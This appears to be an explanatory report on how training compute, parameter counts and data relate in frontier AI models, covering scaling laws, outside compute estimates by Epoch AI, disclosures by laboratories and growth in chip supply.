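# Training compute, model size and multimodal data in frontier AI models: how fast they have grown and how much of AI progress they explain

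## How compute, parameters and data are related

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Nearly all of them developed from large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and that developers then adapt to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Over the past decade, developers have rapidly increased the amount of computation used to train them. Since 2025, many of these models have also had more than a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and have learned from images, audio and video as well as text. Some developers disclose their parameter counts, while outsiders estimate the others. Researchers disagree about how much of AI's progress this growth explains, and about whether models that anyone can download depend more on data than models that developers keep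 on their own computers. Both debates involve training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which are related by simple arithmetic.

A parameter is a number that a neural network learns during training. Most parameters are arranged in large grids called matrices, and the network processes an input by multiplying it by one matrix after another. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, such as a short word, part of a longer word or, in some models, an encoded patch of an image. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise is a measure of speed.

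### The 6ND rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate of training compute that the field still uses. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition: the network multiplies some value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. A model with N parameters therefore spends about 2N operations per token on this forward pass, which ends in a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. That costs about twice as much, because every layer needs two sets of derivatives, one for its parameters and one for the values that flowed into it from the layer before. The sum is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and over D training tokens

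C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports the same calculation in an appendix, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, and gets 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in models of that period. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations one by one for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figure. The error grows when the input is very long, because attention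 then takes more compute per token while 6N stays the same.

### Mixtures of experts

In the rule, N is the number of parameters used to process each token. Dense models use all of their parameters for each token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of theirs.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. To build a mixture of experts, designers replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones side by side, the "experts", and add a router, as *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes. When a token arrives, the router computes a score for every expert. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. The k chosen experts process the token, and the block adds up their outputs, each weighted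 by its score. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), where h is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ an expert and gᵢ its weight, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts.

Doubling the number of experts while keeping k fixed nearly doubles the total parameter count but barely changes the compute per token, because each token still passes through k experts and only the router has more scores to compute. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters in total and 384 experts. The router picks 8 experts for each token, so only 32.6 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, are active at a time. Confusing the total and active counts leads to large errors in compute estimates. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁴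 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the total count in the formula would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times too much.

The inactive parameters take up memory, and each learns from fewer examples. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that if the router sends each token to k of n experts and spreads its choices evenly, each expert processes only k/n of the training tokens, while attention and the router process all of them. For Kimi K2, that fraction is 1/48. Its developers nonetheless reported that adding experts at a fixed active size continued to improve the model. Earlier work cited by Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the benefit shrank as models grew, though Hoffmann's group suspected that this work understated the benefit because it used a fixed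 number of training tokens. With too many experts, each receives so few tokens per step, and the chips exchange so much data, that using fewer FLOP no longer saves time.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Post-training then turns the result into a useful product. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Inference is the use of the finished model, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers.

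Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples take 6N FLOP per token. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, at 2N per token, and then learns from them, at 6N, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N per generated token. If the developers also run a second, frozen copy of the model for comparison, that adds another 2N. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N, so a model's inference compute overtakes its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in pretraining. Compute estimates based on pretraining tokens, like the one for GPT-3 above, leave out post-training, though this omission mattered little in 2020.

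### Loss and perplexity

To tell whether more compute helps, researchers need a measure of how well a model predicts. For each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average over the T tokens of a text that was not in the training data:

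L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, so some laboratories call the loss log-perplexity. A model that assigned a probability of 1/8 to every correct token would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures. Models can be compared on either measure only if they are tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

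### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law, so multiplying one of these quantities by a fixed factor reduces the loss by a fixed factor. Loss was proportional to N^−0.076 when only model size (N) was the constraint, to D^−0.095 when only data (D) was, and to C^−0.050 when compute (C) was the constraint and the developer allocated it well. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

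The more consequential finding by Kaplan's team was that, as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the finding implied training a model more than five times larger on less than twice the data. Developers followed this guidance, training GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

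Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways: from the lowest points of many training curves, from sets of models of different sizes that all used the same compute, and from a formula fitted to every final loss. The exponents for model size came out at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and data should grow together, then, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. The formula is

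L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. If one replaces D by C/6N and looks for the lowest loss, the best N turns out to grow as C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to the square root of C whenever α and β are close to each other.

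DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single comparison at large scale, but it changed how the field built models.

### Why the two papers disagreed

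Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, though plausible, seems to have been mostly wrong. They blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes at each step. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same timetable whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected faults one at a time. It started from an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had before a correction for batch size (the amount of data per training step) lowered their figure to 0.73. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent from 0.86 to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from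 zero, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the timetable to the length of each run, the change Hoffmann's team had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, without lowering the learning rate during the run, brought it to 0.52, and to 0.50 on a second dataset.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, took the Chinchilla formula as true and simulated what Kaplan's team would have found using small models and leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a tiny network. The simulated exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. The miscounting explains about half of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents in Porian's experiments and most of it in Pearce and Song's. Both papers conclude that Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 was an artefact of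 small-scale experiments and that the Chinchilla exponent holds.

### Corrections to the Chinchilla fit

The fitted formula had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 usable data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. They refitted the formula and got different values.

| | Published fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
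|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed, and the paper rounded its values too coarsely. As a result, the published formula contradicted the paper's own advice. Correcting the values removes the contradiction and makes Chinchilla's penalties for finite size and finite training data equal, at 0.08 each, as expected for a well-balanced model.

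The ratio of 20 has held up under further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. The form of the equation is less well supported. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same data, got nearly the corrected values, and found that general-purpose regression methods fit the losses better than the equation did. No theory guarantees that a scaling law of this kind holds outside the range in which it was measured.

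A moderate error in estimating the optimum wastes only a small share of the budget. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the most popular fitting method, which compares models of equal compute, is biased. On the data Meta published for Llama 3, it overstated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated that this error would waste 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

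### A worked budget

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, N = √(10²⁶/120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹, so the best dense model has about 0.9 trillion parameters and trains on about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives similar figures for a model of one trillion parameters, which needs 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens.

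This extrapolates far beyond the paper's equal-compute experiments, which stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than one thirty-thousandth of the budget in the example. The team also saw signs that its method might overestimate the best size for very large models. The ratio also comes from dense models trained on text. For a mixture of experts, N in the compute rule counts only the active parameters, and the total is a separate choice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law with total and active parameters as separate variables to 150 training runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP.

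### Why developers depart from the optimum

The Chinchilla optimum gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores inference, which takes 2N operations per token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the loss and minimises lifetime compute, 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (inference tokens). N multiplies both terms, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more data. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. These percentages rest on the uncorrected Chinchilla values and will be somewhat off, but heavy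 use favours smaller models regardless of those values.

Training a smaller model on more data with the same compute also lowers quality only slightly. If DeepMind had spent Chinchilla's compute at 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the model would have had 22 billion parameters, less than a third of its actual size, and the corrected formula predicts a loss less than 1% higher. A cruder curve in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), read off DeepMind's charts, gives an increase closer to 3%. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and at 1,000 for some larger ones, although more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

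Developers have trained some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. *UberWeb* estimates that this took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 120 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues write that developers still often train the largest models near the optimum. The 6ND rule gives about 39 tokens per parameter for the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. A developer may train a small model on a huge number of tokens only because it expects many people to run the model, so the choice is weak evidence that the developer believes in data over scale.

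### Open-weight and fully open models

Llama 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are open-weight models, which means only that anyone can download their parameters and run them. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so others can inspect what it learned from and in principle repeat the work. The difference affects how far one can trust the numbers in the 6ND rule. Outsiders can count an open-weight model's total and active parameters (N) in its files but must rely on the developer's figure for D, whereas they can check both for a fully open model. A closed model is available only through a service run by the developer or its partners, and outsiders have to estimate N and D unless the developer publishes them.

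## Outside estimates of training compute

For a closed model, outsiders usually know neither of the numbers that the 6ND rule needs, so they have to estimate its training compute from other evidence. Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute whose researchers corrected the Chinchilla fit, maintains the main public collection of such estimates. Its database covers more than 3,200 models going back to 1950 and is the source of the widely quoted figure that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

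### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for a model's training compute if one is published. Otherwise, according to Epoch's *Estimation*, its researchers prefer to count operations, either with the 6ND rule or by adding up the work of each layer. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer gives enough detail for a count by layer. Each token takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations on the forward pass and three times that in training, so 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens take 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3, three years later, used about 45,000 times as much. Counting is accurate to within about 10% for ordinary models, but it requires the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

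When a developer keeps those secret, its hardware may still be known. The second method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which is how many bits the chip used to store each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a wrong guess about the format can change the estimate more than a wrong guess about utilisation. For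 MedBERT, a small medical model, Epoch says that not knowing such details could put its estimate off by a factor of four.

A reported training cost can be used to estimate compute when the number of chips and the running time are unknown. Epoch's guide gives no separate recipe, but dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the cost was $30 million and an hour on an Nvidia H100 cost $2.50, Anthropic could have bought 12 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, that gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with the company's statement. This method has all the sources of error of the hardware method, and it also depends on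 the assumed price and on what the developer included in "cost".

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It also checks whether the estimate holds when some scores are left out. The method's weak point is its assumption that all the models get the same performance from the same compute. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. The method would still overestimate the compute of a developer whose better algorithms earned higher scores from the same compute. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume such a relationship.

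Each entry in the database has one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A hardware estimate in which only the utilisation is uncertain counts as Confident. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is Speculative because Epoch had only second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. With that label, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a 90% interval of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

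Two of Epoch's conventions affect how its figures compare with other estimates. The main column includes the compute for pretraining and for any earlier model the developer built on, while fine-tuning compute has a separate column. Epoch also counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

### Five times a year

The frontier trend includes only language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. At the time of that analysis, 42 models in the database qualified.

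Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). At that rate, compute doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6 months. More chips, better chips and longer runs all contributed. Epoch says the trend among the top five has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period, which is what fivefold annual growth produces in 5.7 years. Comparing individual models can give a different rate. Compute rose 1,600-fold, or a little over 4 times a year, from GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and Epoch puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

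Errors of the size Epoch admits would have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate, because the series covers such a large range. If all the recent estimates were three times too high and the early ones correct, true growth would be roughly 4.1 times a year. If the recent ones were ten times too high, it would be about 3.3 times a year. Random errors in the estimates for single models mostly cancel out, but a shared mistake, such as assuming that every laboratory devotes the same share of its chips to one run, can distort the growth rate.

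The estimated growth rate depends little on which models are counted. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year for all notable models, for frontier models, for the top language models and for each of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a factor of 4.4 a year for models since 2010.

However, the rule picks the models with the most compute, which are often not the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes in a footnote that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did exceed 3 times GPT-4's compute, but it did not clearly beat its competitors'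 best models. The 5× trend therefore describes the largest publicly known training runs, while the compute used to train the most capable models grew much more slowly, at least until late 2025.

### Models above 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed five months later, and Epoch's summary of its main findings still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. The summary may have been out of date, since the data centre it listed as the largest had less than half the capacity of the one on the November dashboard. But if the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and the summary listed no run near that size.

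Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It first projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and drew samples from that distribution. The middle scenario gave 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80. For 2030, the range widened to 61 to 528.

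These are counts of new training runs, so a model and the versions post-trained from it count once. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was post-trained from, are one entry. The projection also covers only models that the public knows about and whose compute Epoch can estimate. In 2025, Epoch thought the largest models of any period would likely be public. That was reasonable when developers announced their biggest runs, but it is harder to rely on now that several laboratories keep their strongest models private.

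### The drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor.

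Nobody outside OpenAI knows either figure. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it across several and aimed for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates closer to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026).

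Epoch explains that until 2024, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Then developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used in pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates, from limited data, that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

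That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Post-training a very large model takes many slow, expensive experiments, as well as tasks and data that people have to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch's analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and had considered this a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. This account is an outside inference that fits what OpenAI released and when, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

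The drop applies only to the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Media reports collected in Epoch's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, which a database with one training compute figure per model does not include.

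Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would return to the old trend and probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would close a hundredfold gap with pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch said that a shortage of good pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prove the forecast wrong.

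OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute, so the forecast remains untested. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, offers some indirect evidence for it. The post interprets OpenAI's measurements as showing little progress in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. More compute could have produced that improvement, but so could better algorithms or data.

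### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published a rare direct statement about training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which is mainly about pretraining loss, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

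Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, also reported him saying that the disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish used the figure to argue for stricter rules for his own company, which makes it more credible.

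Outsiders had guessed higher. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, and he thinks Claude Mythos 5 is probably one of them. He used the hardware method and assumed every input: 200,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, drawing 300 megawatts and running for three months at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. *My picture of the present in AI* also estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for models of this class. Its estimate also starts from the hardware that companies were likely to have, so it does not independently confirm Nesov's.

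| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | estimated from rumours |
| Grok 3 (2025) | above 10²⁶ | estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ | outside guesses |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (2025) | less than GPT-4.5 | estimated by Epoch AI |
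| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | disclosed by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ | outside guess |

Anthropic's statement and the guess for Mythos can both be true, because the statement covers only "most" models. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and each model counts once regardless of its size. Nesov made this argument the next day in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while several of the earlier Opus models used less.

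The gap would be slightly wider if the estimates covered the same stages of training. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Nesov's guesses cover only pretraining, so they should be lower than a total for the same model.

The disclosure doesn't mention any Opus model, but it led Nesov to lower his guess for them. He had supposed that Opus 4 and its successors started from a pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he now thinks about a quarter of that is more likely. One factor of two comes from the number of chips, which he lowers from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The other applies if Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers, because each chip would then have done half as many operations per second as he had assumed. The same fourfold correction would lower the guess for Mythos to about 3 × 10²⁶, which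 is also the figure Nesov now uses as a hypothetical for Fable 5.0. That would still be above 10²⁶, but below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

What counts as a model's own training is less clear. In 2025, Epoch asked whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote training data for it. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 in this way. If so, a model could be below 10²⁶ FLOP by the usual count and still owe its ability to a much larger run. Anthropic has not said how it counts such cases.

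The disclosure does not contradict the 5× trend either. A model below 10²⁶ FLOP would be too small to rank among the five largest, so most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the series. The disclosure does strengthen Epoch's 2025 footnote. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than a year later Anthropic was still setting records with models below 10²⁶. Growth in compute is well documented for the largest known runs, and Epoch's dashboard describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". But a good part of Anthropic's progress in 2026 came without a matching increase in compute per model.

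These figures have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for SB 53, California's frontier AI law. McCandlish argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss some highly capable models, and said that Anthropic had recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ since June 2026. backslashN concluded that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may fail if small, unmonitored ones are enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the newest methods are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶.

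### When laboratories stop publishing

Epoch's data had gaps even before the largest companies became secretive. For 2023, it knew of 70 notable models that were not built on earlier ones, and had compute figures for 44 of them. Such gaps have little effect on a trend as long as the missing models are ordinary ones. The frontier series, however, depends on only five models at a time, and if a laboratory doesn't disclose its largest run, a smaller model takes its place in the ranking. Measured growth then slows even if real growth does not. Grok 4's long stay at the top of the ranking could mean that nobody trained anything much larger for more than a year, or that somebody did and did not disclose it, and there is no way to tell which from the database.

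Researchers can guess the missing figures, but the guesses are biased. If they estimate a secret run from the size of a company's data centres, their figure will rise whenever the data centres grow, whether or not the company used the extra chips for training. Nesov has cut his guess for the Opus models to a quarter of its original value, which suggests how large the resulting error can be. Benchmark scores are no better, because estimating compute from them requires assuming how efficient the developer is, which is itself disputed in the argument about scaling.

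Outside evaluators with access to a laboratory's data cannot always publish it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they divide their compute among uses. Such reports would cover the experiments that a figure for one training run leaves out, but restoring Epoch's series would also require laboratories to publish the training compute of each model.

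## Chips, data centres and spending

Outsiders know more about how much computing capacity exists than about how much of it went into any one model. A laboratory can keep the size of a training run secret, but the chips, data centres and spending behind it are harder to hide. Chip makers report their sales, data centres need permits and power lines, and listed companies must publish accounts.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

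Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the three sources of growth in training compute for leading models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.65 times a year, less than the 4.17 times that Epoch measured directly. The rates come from different samples, because developers disclose different details about different models. Among models for which Epoch knew all three quantities, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Utilisation may have added a little, growing by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

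Training costs have grown more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computing each year. With compute growing 5× a year and performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, costs would grow about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown 3.5× a year.

### The supply of chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates, in figures dated 5 November 2026, that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. It measures capacity in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip (H100-equivalents). In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the capacity sold each quarter had grown about sixfold. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to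 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Combined with the 49% rise in performance per dollar, that would increase the capacity bought by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), in line with the sales estimate.

Growth within a single year can be much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's. All the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025 totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents.

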